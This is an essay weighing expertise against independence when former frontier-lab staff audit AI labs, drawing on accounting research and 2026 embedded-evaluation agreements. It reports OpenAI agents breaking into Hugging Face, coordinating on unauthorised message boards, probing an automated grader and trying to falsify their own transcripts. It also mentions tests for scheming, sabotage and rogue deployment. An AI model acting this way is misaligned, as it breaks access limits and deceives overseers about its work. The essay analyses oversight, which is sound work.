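# Hiring Former Frontier-Lab Staff as AI Auditors: Expertise versus Independence

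## Who audits frontier AI labs, and what independence means

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A small number of outside organisations check some of the claims these companies make about the safety of their models. These organisations often recruit former lab employees, since few other people know how a lab trains a model, monitors it and decides to release it. But a former employee may still have friends at the lab, own shares in it or be legally bound to keep its secrets. Financial auditing has a related problem. Auditors have long left their firms to work for companies whose books they had checked, and researchers and regulators have spent decades studying how this affects audits.

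### What an audit examines

An auditor is a person or organisation outside the lab that examines its models or practices and reports on them. Most of the work so far has been on models. Auditors measure what a model can do, such as finishing a long software task alone, and how it tends to behave, such as whether it misleads its users. In February 2026, Apollo Research, which specialises in AI deception, tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex for deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend). The model got near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and beat the human baselines.

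An audit can also cover the company. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI would like this to work. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into one argument that the company has the risks of some activity under control, and its writers must state any remaining risk. OpenAI wants outside assessors to check whether the evidence holds up, whether the team kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether the training methods reward deception. It also wants them to attack the safeguards to see whether they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions.

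An auditor needs logs, internal documents and conversations with staff to learn whether a team kept to its own conditions, and can't learn this by testing a model. A former employee's knowledge is probably most useful for this kind of check.

Most organisations that do this work are called evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave and builds tools to study them. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body. In a Future of Life Institute survey of the labs (2025), OpenAI listed the UK institute, its US counterpart, METR, Apollo and the company Pattern Labs as outside testers of its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term "third party assessments" for evaluations that confirm, or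 add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations.

"Evaluation" describes this work more accurately than "audit". A financial auditor has a legal right to see a company's books and judges them against published accounting standards, whereas an AI evaluator sees what the lab agrees to show and has no accepted standard to apply. METR's staff have declined to call their early tests of GPT-4 and Claude audits, because they ran them under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose what they found.

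Access has improved since then, but the labs still control much of what is published. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) got the final model, a "railfree" version of it and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed an internal Anthropic document for METR, using only the document itself. Anthropic could veto their report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions, though outside readers have to take that on trust.

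### The pledges of September 2026 and the agreements of November

An embedded auditor is an outside auditor who works inside the lab for a period with access to internal systems. The idea became central to the debate in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. CNBC (2026) reported that he made the pledge in an essay calling for slower development of advanced models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised on 12 September to match it. OpenAI was under some pressure at the time because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July, and staff from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had gone in to investigate.

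Anthropic started with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and said it would fund the work itself because of the urgency. According to CNBC, Anthropic also said that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. It was in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to bring their own funding.

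On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's general description of the access as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training). The details differ a lot among the four organisations.

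Apollo Research has the longest placement inside a lab that anyone has announced. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training encourages models to try to subvert their own alignment or the systems that control them, whether tests can elicit such attempts, whether the attempts happen when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether they would show in the models' reasoning. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, their access will include relevant code and datasets, records of training runs and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad.

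METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stretch of training in which the model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the terms of all four agreements, points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment and had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing on what it will cover.

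Of the assessors, Transluce has announced the shortest stay and published the most complete account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, from early December, to review the tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the task) that OpenAI runs after training. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and can read many old transcripts and the safety case documentation. They can request more models or material during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but pays neither Transluce nor its staff. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about the internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will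 receive the full report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027.

Unlike the others, Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

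OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones found that OpenAI had the power to approve team members in many cases. This is a strange arrangement for former OpenAI employees, because the company helps judge whether their ties to it disqualify them. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* do cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

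OpenAI has similar control over interviews. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest names. If someone OpenAI has not selected approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. The assessors cannot publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so publicly.

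Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the program falls short of that. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that an employee can ask a colleague a question without first getting the colleague onto a list. She also said that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Zvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October, said the company had overpromised in September and now wanted to walk the promise back quietly.

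OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it has a process for getting official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

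The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, and Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But the agreements may still be a decent start. Nathan Calvin, who criticizes METR's narrow scope, considers them reasonable if better ones follow, and OpenAI signed them voluntarily. Wider access alone would not determine what the public gets to read. METR spent months on a deep-access investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and estimated the acceleration at about twofold. But Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted from the public version some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

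Terms like these make former employees more useful. If an assessor has to request each further piece of access, it helps a great deal to know what to ask for, and someone who never worked at the lab may not know that a particular log or dashboard exists. A former employee is also more likely to have old friends among the approved interviewees.

### Independence and the threats to it

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact when the audited company has no influence on the auditor's judgement. The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants calls this "independence of mind". An auditor is independent in appearance when an outsider who knows the circumstances would have no good reason to doubt that the auditor is free of influence.

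An auditor can be independent in fact without appearing so. METR's October review may have been independent, but Anthropic's veto gave outsiders a reason to question that. A former employee who left a lab in anger and holds no shares might be its harshest examiner and still look compromised on paper. Conversely, an auditor who has never worked at a lab may look independent while hoping for a job at one, which no disclosure form will catch.

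The accountants' code sorts the dangers to independence into five threats, and three of them matter most for people who have worked in labs.

- A self-review threat is the risk that auditors judge leniently work that they did or approved themselves. A researcher who designed a lab's sabotage tests joins an evaluator, and a year later has to decide whether those tests are good enough.
- A familiarity threat is the risk that a long or close association makes an auditor too trusting. An evaluator accepts her former manager's account of an incident without asking for the logs, because he was always straight with her.
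- A self-interest threat is the risk that money or career prospects influence a finding. An evaluator who still owns shares in a lab must decide whether to report a flaw that could delay its next model.

The other two threats the code lists are advocacy, where an auditor promotes the client's position, and intimidation, where pressure from the client deters the auditor from acting objectively.

Organisations face these threats as well as individuals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report might ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" METR, which had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months of fundraising, took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. This removes the risk of losing a fee, but OpenAI could still decline to renew METR's access. METR also has fewer than 50 full-time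 staff, compared with the thousands who work at the leading labs.

### Which way people move

In a lab-to-auditor move, someone leaves a lab to work for an organisation that audits labs. This can raise all three threats, though some may last longer than others. The self-review threat shrinks as the lab replaces the systems that the person built, which in this industry may take only a year or two. Friendships probably fade more slowly. The threat from a shareholding lasts until the owner sells it.

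Staff can also move from an auditor to a lab, much as a financial auditor might join a client. The self-interest threat arises before the move, because an evaluator who wants a job offer from a lab has a reason not to annoy it. The familiarity threat arises afterwards, when the remaining auditors have to question a former colleague. That colleague also knows their methods and could help the lab prepare for them.

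Some people move from a lab to an auditor and back to a lab, or from an auditor to a lab and out again. An auditor who may return to a lab is the hardest case, because she has both a former employee's ties and a job seeker's hopes. Selling her shares removes only part of her interest in the company's goodwill. Most of the evidence from accounting concerns auditors who joined their clients, so it applies more directly to people who leave auditors for labs than to people who come from labs.

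There are three positions on when a former employee's expertise outweighs the risk to independence. The first is to recruit from the labs, on the grounds that an auditor who cannot find the problem is of little use, however independent. The second is to let former staff audit any lab except the one they left. The third is to hire them under restrictions, such as a cooling-off period (a fixed wait between working on one side of an audit and working on the other), the sale of their shares, or recusal (standing aside from a particular audit because of a conflict of interest). People who favour restrictions may still disagree about whether a former employee should ever be the lead auditor of their old firm, responsible for the audit's scope, conclusions and report.

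## The case for recruiting auditors from the labs

The argument for hiring former lab staff begins with a shortage of qualified people. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and that many people who have it own shares in a lab. They warn that excluding all of them "could leave the pool of qualified auditors too small". They make this argument with some reluctance, because they also want restrictions on such people. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, also points out that the few people who combine technical and governance knowledge often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. METR tries to match these offers, and its *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top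 AI labs".

Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, also draws on what he saw in seven years at OpenAI. He told Kahn that "companies are figuring out the norms of this kind of thing on their own" and that nobody forces them to work with outside experts. His nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), accepts donations from current and former lab employees below executive rank. Brundage described these donors as "people who know where the bodies are buried", and an auditor would want to hire such people for that knowledge. METR refuses donations from frontier-lab employees but hires people who used to work at the labs.

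### What a former employee knows

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a lab followed its own testing rules before it released a model. She needs checkpoints, training logs, monitoring alerts and records of internal use, which are probably spread over several systems run by different teams. An auditor who used to work at the lab knows roughly where to find them. She may also remember that the lab tends to keep training a model after the safety team has tested it, and so ask for both versions and compare them.

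A written policy may name the person who approves a release, but an auditor won't learn from it how people argued beforehand. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, often had to settle disputes between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team. A former colleague would know to interview Murati and the researchers who lost the argument, while an outsider who had read only the policy would probably interview whoever signed the approval.

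Sources told Fortune that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. An auditor couldn't detect the time limit from a list of completed tests. Somebody who had run those tests would know how long each one normally takes, and could work out which ones the team must have shortened or skipped.

An outside auditor often can't tell whether a lab is describing a real obstacle or making an excuse. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack last summer, it asked when each of the agents' actions had happened. OpenAI replied that reconstructing the times wasn't feasible with the staff time and computing available. That may well have been true, and OpenAI did retrieve exact times for 20 actions so that METR could check its own estimates. But a former OpenAI infrastructure engineer would have had a good idea of how much work the full reconstruction involved.

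Inside knowledge seems to matter less for testing the models themselves. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. She told Daniel Filan in a July 2024 podcast, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that she hadn't seen much evidence of the labs keeping really good benchmarks to themselves. Her team tested GPT-4 before its release and forecast how soon the public would get it to do things the team had thought impossible. This happened less than they expected, so the outside testers don't seem to have missed much. Working at a lab doesn't guarantee a good result either. An Anthropic research engineer scored nothing on one of the team's tasks after spending all the available time on an ambitious approach that failed.

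Barnes did see a need for such people, though. She said that tasks only top machine-learning engineers can do are hard to build and check because there are so few of those engineers. She also worried more about underestimating a model on tasks that differ a lot from what labs train it to do. Someone who has worked on that training should be better at judging how much a task differs.

### Who has moved from a lab to an auditor

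The best-known moves are the following.

- Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to form ARC Evals, the evaluation arm of the Alignment Research Center, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on METR hosted by PrivacyTools. ARC Evals became independent in December 2023 and is now METR. METR's profile *Beth Barnes* adds that at OpenAI she helped develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before release.
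- Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving led a safety research team at Google DeepMind, after an earlier period at OpenAI. By the middle of 2024 both had senior posts at the UK institute, Leung as chief technology officer and Irving as a research director and later chief scientist.
- Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and announced AVERI in January 2026. He had been senior adviser for AGI readiness, as Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, describe the job. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can.
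- Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 and now works at METR. According to METR's profile *Tom Cunningham*, he co-wrote research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, and at METR he works on methods for measuring what AI systems can do.

Brundage only partly fits this list, because AVERI promotes audits and works on standards for them but doesn't plan to conduct any. He told Kahn he would like to see "dream teams" of people from audit firms, cybersecurity testing firms, AI safety nonprofits and perhaps universities. He didn't list former lab staff separately, though some of the nonprofits already employ them.

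Barnes is the most relevant case because she left OpenAI in 2022 and her team at ARC Evals then tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. There seems to be no published comparison showing whether her background, or any other auditor's, led to findings that other testers would have missed.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives a better sense of where inside knowledge would help. It was carried out by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a METR contractor. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had posted on an unauthorised message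 board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

Three people can't read that much in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR calls them "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while drawing a figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators had no time to properly read the results of several searches they ran. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators in its analysis.

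METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow set of seven questions about what the agents did and why. The team could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well OpenAI had investigated the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers as well.

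A former OpenAI engineer on METR's team would have faced the same seven questions and the same locked model. She might have chosen better transcripts to read, but she couldn't have read 1,300 of them in six days either. She also would have had no more freedom to publish, because OpenAI could redact any non-public information and limited METR to thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private version of the report had over a hundred.

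It is less clear whether she could have got better data sooner. On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more when the team asked for a broader set. OpenAI later explained that its staff had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The set had large gaps. When the investigators looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, they found only three among their transcripts. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. For the third visit it ran a much simpler search, for transcripts from that week that mentioned the message board. METR estimates that with these transcripts it had a bit over 90% of the activity.

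Someone who knew OpenAI's records might have asked for that search on the first evening. But METR sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data on 3 August, only five days after arriving, and offered to go ahead without it. OpenAI accepted the offer because assembling everything would have taken substantial extra time, and on 15 August the team got something close to what it had wanted. Inside knowledge might have saved up to five days, but the other twelve depended on OpenAI. Even five days may be an overestimate, because OpenAI's own staff were still working out what had happened.

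The investigators also began with some wrong ideas, and Cotra (2026) lists five of hers in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She expected a few agents, perhaps copies that one agent had started, but found 1,200 separate ones. She assumed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks, but most of them wanted to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work. She also suspected that press reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other were garbled. The team discovered only on its second-to-last day that agents had been trying to falsify their own transcripts.

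A recent OpenAI employee could probably have corrected at least one of these ideas. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Anyone who knew this would have started by looking for the boards, and might have asked sooner how many agents were using them. The team found most of the other surprises in the records, and for those it mainly needed more time.

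METR also had to trust OpenAI on some claims, such as that nobody had redacted the transcripts and that no critical step in the incident occurred between 26 June and 6 July. A former employee could have judged whether these claims were plausible, but would have needed access to OpenAI's systems to check them.

On the whole, restricted access and lack of time hindered the investigators more than their unfamiliarity with OpenAI did. A longer stay can also teach outsiders some of what employees know. For an earlier METR report, a red-teamer (someone who plays the attacker in a security test) spent three weeks inside Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes his task, which was to imagine himself as an evil version of the company's model Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. Apollo's team will have four months at OpenAI, and by the end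 they may be able to navigate the company's records about as well as someone who left a year ago.

### How long the knowledge lasts

The main objection to giving up a lot for inside knowledge is that it goes out of date, as the message boards also show. Someone who left OpenAI in July might have heard about the boards, but someone who left in March would have known no more about them than Cotra did. Barnes left more than three years before the models started making the boards, and Brundage left about a year and a half before.

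A former employee's knowledge of a lab probably stays useful longest where the lab changes slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors review governance, safety culture, release approvals and incident response once or twice a year, since these change slowly. Auditors would review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the behaviour of deployed models continuously. What a former employee knows about a particular log may be useless within months, while her sense of how the company behaves as a launch date approaches could be good for years. That sense can also go out of date suddenly, when people leave or the company reorganises. For example, anyone who had watched Murati to learn how OpenAI settled disputes had to start again when she left.

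Former lab staff also have inside knowledge mainly of the areas they worked in. Cunningham worked on economic research at OpenAI, which would not have taught him where the company keeps its training logs. An auditor who wants to examine a lab's monitoring needs someone who worked on monitoring or something closely related. Hiring a former OpenAI employee without such experience may add very little expertise, and outsiders will still worry about the auditor's independence.

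The most useful recruit is someone who left the lab recently and worked on the systems under audit, but she also poses the greatest self-review threat, because she would be assessing her own work. Waiting until the lab has replaced those systems would reduce the threat, but by then much of what she knew about them would no longer be useful.

### Evidence from financial audits

In related work, accounting researchers have measured how audit quality changes with tenure, the number of years an audit firm has worked for the same client. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) compared three groups of companies audited by the largest American firms: those whose auditor was in its second or third year, those whose auditor had served for four to eight years, and those whose auditor had served for nine or more.

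One of their measures was unexpected accruals. Accruals are income and expenses that a company records before any cash changes hands, so they depend partly on managers' estimates. If they are much larger or smaller than expected given the company's circumstances, managers may have been manipulating earnings. Johnson and colleagues found larger unexpected accruals in a company's second and third years with an auditor than in the middle group, but no drop in quality among companies that had kept their auditor for nine years or more.

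Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures*, studied 117 companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998. Auditors in the early years of an engagement were more likely to have omitted a warning of serious doubt about the company's survival from their last report before the bankruptcy.

Both results fit the idea that auditors need a few years to learn where a client's problems are, but they also fit other explanations. An audit firm that has just won a client may be anxious to keep it, and a company that changes auditors may have more to hide than one that doesn't. Neither study can fully separate these explanations from the effect of knowledge.

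Tenure is also only a rough proxy for having been an employee. An auditor with ten years' tenure learned about the company by checking its accounts and never had to defend them, while a former employee learned by doing the company's work. She may know about things no auditor has seen, but she may also have approved them, and she may miss whatever her old colleagues miss. Tenure also measures how long the firm has audited a client, not how long any one person has. The American profession's own rules at the time made lead partners rotate off large public clients after seven years, so the long engagements in these studies often had a fairly new person in charge. The finding that quality held up after nine years therefore offers little reassurance about individuals with long personal ties.

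If knowledge does explain the results, they also support a different policy, sending the same auditors back every year. All four of OpenAI's embedded assessments are first attempts, and the accounting studies suggest that auditors miss the most on their first attempt. Transluce plans to return in early 2027, and may learn a good deal about OpenAI that way without hiring anyone from there.

### Are the recruits dissenters?

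A supporter of recruitment can accept that former employees are biased and still argue that their bias makes audits better. On this view, people who leave a lab to work for an auditor are often unhappy with what they saw there, so they will be harder on the lab than an outsider would.

eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that Cunningham left OpenAI after growing frustrated there, and describes accusations that the company censored its economic research to play down the harms of AI. At least two people left over the alleged censorship. Fortune also reported that by August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Many of them were probably dissatisfied.

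But Cunningham is the only one of the five people above with a documented grievance of this kind, and it concerned economic research. He now works on measuring models' capabilities, and he may have no disagreement with OpenAI about that. When Brundage left OpenAI, it was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led, and he criticises the labs for writing their own rules, but AVERI's plans depend on persuading those labs to accept audits. Moving to an auditor also doesn't necessarily show dissent. METR pays salaries close to those at the labs, though as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer, so a recruit may simply have found the work more interesting.

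Even a former employee who truly disagreed with her lab may be lenient about parts of its work. She may be furious with the executives and still trust her old team completely, and an argument over release dates won't make her any more sceptical of a monitoring tool she helped to build. Where she is hostile, the lab can use her hostility to dismiss her findings, and readers will find it hard to judge how much to discount them. A grudge might make her look harder for problems, which is useful if her colleagues check what she finds, but it is a poor reason to put her in charge.

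OpenAI has the power to approve the members of Transluce's team, and it has the most reason to refuse outspoken critics. The former employees it approves may therefore be those who are friendlier to the company.

Having dissenters on staff would not remove an auditor's need for access either. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team worried that a company might not invite outsiders in again after a serious incident if the experience went badly. METR acknowledges that this worry affected some of its judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. A former employee with a grievance might have argued for a harsher draft, but METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to come back.

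## The case for keeping former lab staff off audits of their old employer

A former OpenAI employee on METR's team could have mentioned the agents' unauthorised message boards on the first day of the Hugging Face investigation. But she might also have been so used to these boards that she told her colleagues to ignore them.

Barring former staff from auditing the lab they left would still let them audit others. Someone who had worked at OpenAI could examine Anthropic or Google DeepMind and still use most of her technical skill. At OpenAI, she might take the lab's assumptions for granted, go easy on former colleagues, or have to judge her own work. She could do any of these while being completely honest, so a promise to be objective wouldn't help much.

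Writers on AI assessment have said more about financial conflicts of interest than about other kinds. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some assessors will come from AI companies and may hold shares they can't yet sell, and that others may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. They argue that such ties can weaken scrutiny even without fraud. But a former employee can eventually sell her shares and can rule out going back. The best argument for keeping her off audits of her old lab concerns the influences that would remain after she did both.

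### Shared assumptions

A lab's safety staff work from a list of threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could cause serious harm. They design tests for those harms, and over time they get a sense of which odd results are normal. Someone who spent three years working with them will probably begin an audit with the same list. If the list leaves something out, she will struggle to notice, because she would have to doubt what her former colleagues all took for granted.

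Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, tries to explain why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the 2007–2009 financial crisis. The usual theory of regulatory capture is that officials side with an industry out of self-interest, for example because their agency depends on it for funding or because they hope for better-paid jobs there. Kwak, a law professor, adds what he calls cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does and may give it the same decisions it could have got through bribery, while honestly believing that they are serving the public.

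Kwak thinks regulators are more likely to accept a view from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone they know socially. He tells a story about a 2010 visit to a large financial company by the team setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to a person he took for a member of the team. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the company's existing regulator.

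Much weaker signs of status have produced similar effects in the laboratory. In one experiment that Kwak cites, researchers labelled some people "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the people they regulate and share many friends with them, where the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can identify with, and where the issues are technically complex. All of this is true of frontier AI. The labs pay extremely well and describe their work as important for humanity, and their safety staff have much the same training as the evaluators. The complexity may matter most. Kwak argues that when people can't settle a question on the evidence, they rely on how much they trust the person making the argument. An evaluator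 often can't check what a lab tells her, and a former employee has more reason than most to trust the lab.

Kwak (2013), writing in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, has no data of his own and admits that in most cases nobody could prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. He says the main difficulty is telling it apart from ideology. The same difficulty arises with auditors. A former Anthropic researcher who thinks Anthropic's threat models are sensible may have picked up that view from her colleagues, or she may have joined Anthropic because she already held it. She may also be right, in which case taking her off the audit would gain nothing.

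In at least one clear case in AI, competent testers overlooked something for years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested commercial face-recognition systems, but until 2019 it did not measure whether they made more mistakes with some groups than with others. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this changed after an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, published an audit called Gender Shades. The systems turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

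NIST's testers had the skills to find this, but they hadn't been looking for it. An auditor who used to run a lab's own tests could easily overlook a question in the same way. But NIST is a government agency and doesn't sell face recognition, so testers can also have this problem without having worked for the company they test.

### Loyalty to former colleagues

Kwak also gives an example of social ties from Lake Charles, Louisiana, where a federal agency inspected offshore oil platforms. One of its employees said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. They had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected, and some had been friends with them all their lives. This shows how close an inspector can be to the industry, but not that anyone in Lake Charles was lenient.

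Accounting researchers have tried to measure the effect of attachment directly. They use the term "client identification" for an auditor's feeling of oneness with a client, which becomes part of how she sees herself. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practising auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to give way to the client's preferred position. Auditors with more experience, or a stronger attachment to their profession, were less likely to do so.

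Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, got similar results from 141 auditors in Sweden who worked outside the four largest firms. In another Swedish survey of 198 auditors, Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2017) found that auditors were less objective when they saw the client's leaders as inspiring, and that identification with the client explained only part of this effect. People often join a frontier lab because they admire its leaders.

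The auditors in these surveys became attached to companies they were auditing. A former employee has belonged to the company, so she may well identify with it more strongly, unless she left because she had stopped believing in it. The surveys also can't show whether identifying with a client causes auditors to give way to it. An auditor who has given way several times may start to identify with the client afterwards, to feel better about having done so.

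Some kinds of attachment may even help. Herda and Lavelle (2015), in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, found that identification with a client and commitment to it had opposite effects on objectivity. If identification makes auditors more lenient, as the other surveys suggest, then commitment would make them stricter. This is plausible for AI, since a former employee who still cares about her old lab may press hard on a flaw because she doesn't want the lab to cause a disaster.

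Some evidence also comes from real inspections. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. They also cite a study of credit ratings, in which teams that dealt directly with clients were less accurate. Long engagements with the same financial audit firm showed no such effect, but their lead partners rotated. Familiarity between individuals is probably a greater danger than a long relationship between organizations, and a former employee knows the people at a lab better than an inspector who visits once a year.

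Loyalty can affect an audit even after the auditor has found a problem. She must still decide whether to call it a lapse or a serious failure, and whether to put it in the summary or deep in the report. If the person responsible used to sit next to her, she will probably find it easier to think of reasons it wasn't so bad.

### Judging one's own past work

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that most auditors who yield to a conflict of interest don't realise it. They review earlier research and present no new data. They describe how an auditor might slide into approving fraud over four years. In the first year she lets a borderline practice pass. In the second she overlooks something slightly worse, because objecting would mean she had been wrong the year before. In the third she approves a clear violation, and in the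 fourth she helps the client hide it.

A former lab employee may have taken the first of these steps before she became an auditor. If she approved a sabotage test while working at the lab, and the lab still uses it, she can't call the test inadequate without admitting that she approved an inadequate test, whereas an outsider could criticize it without making such an admission.

The best evidence that a past role distorts later judgement comes from three experiments in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. The first involved 139 auditors whom one of the four largest American accounting firms had recently hired from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal. The auditors read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and the other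 half imagined that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

That difference is modest, but the auditors were only imagining who employed them, and they were on their guard after Andersen's collapse. As a possible remedy, the experiment also had some auditors work out their own answer before judging the company's, since people may too readily accept a figure they are given. This made no significant difference. Asking a former employee to form her own view before she reads the lab's safety case may therefore not help much either.

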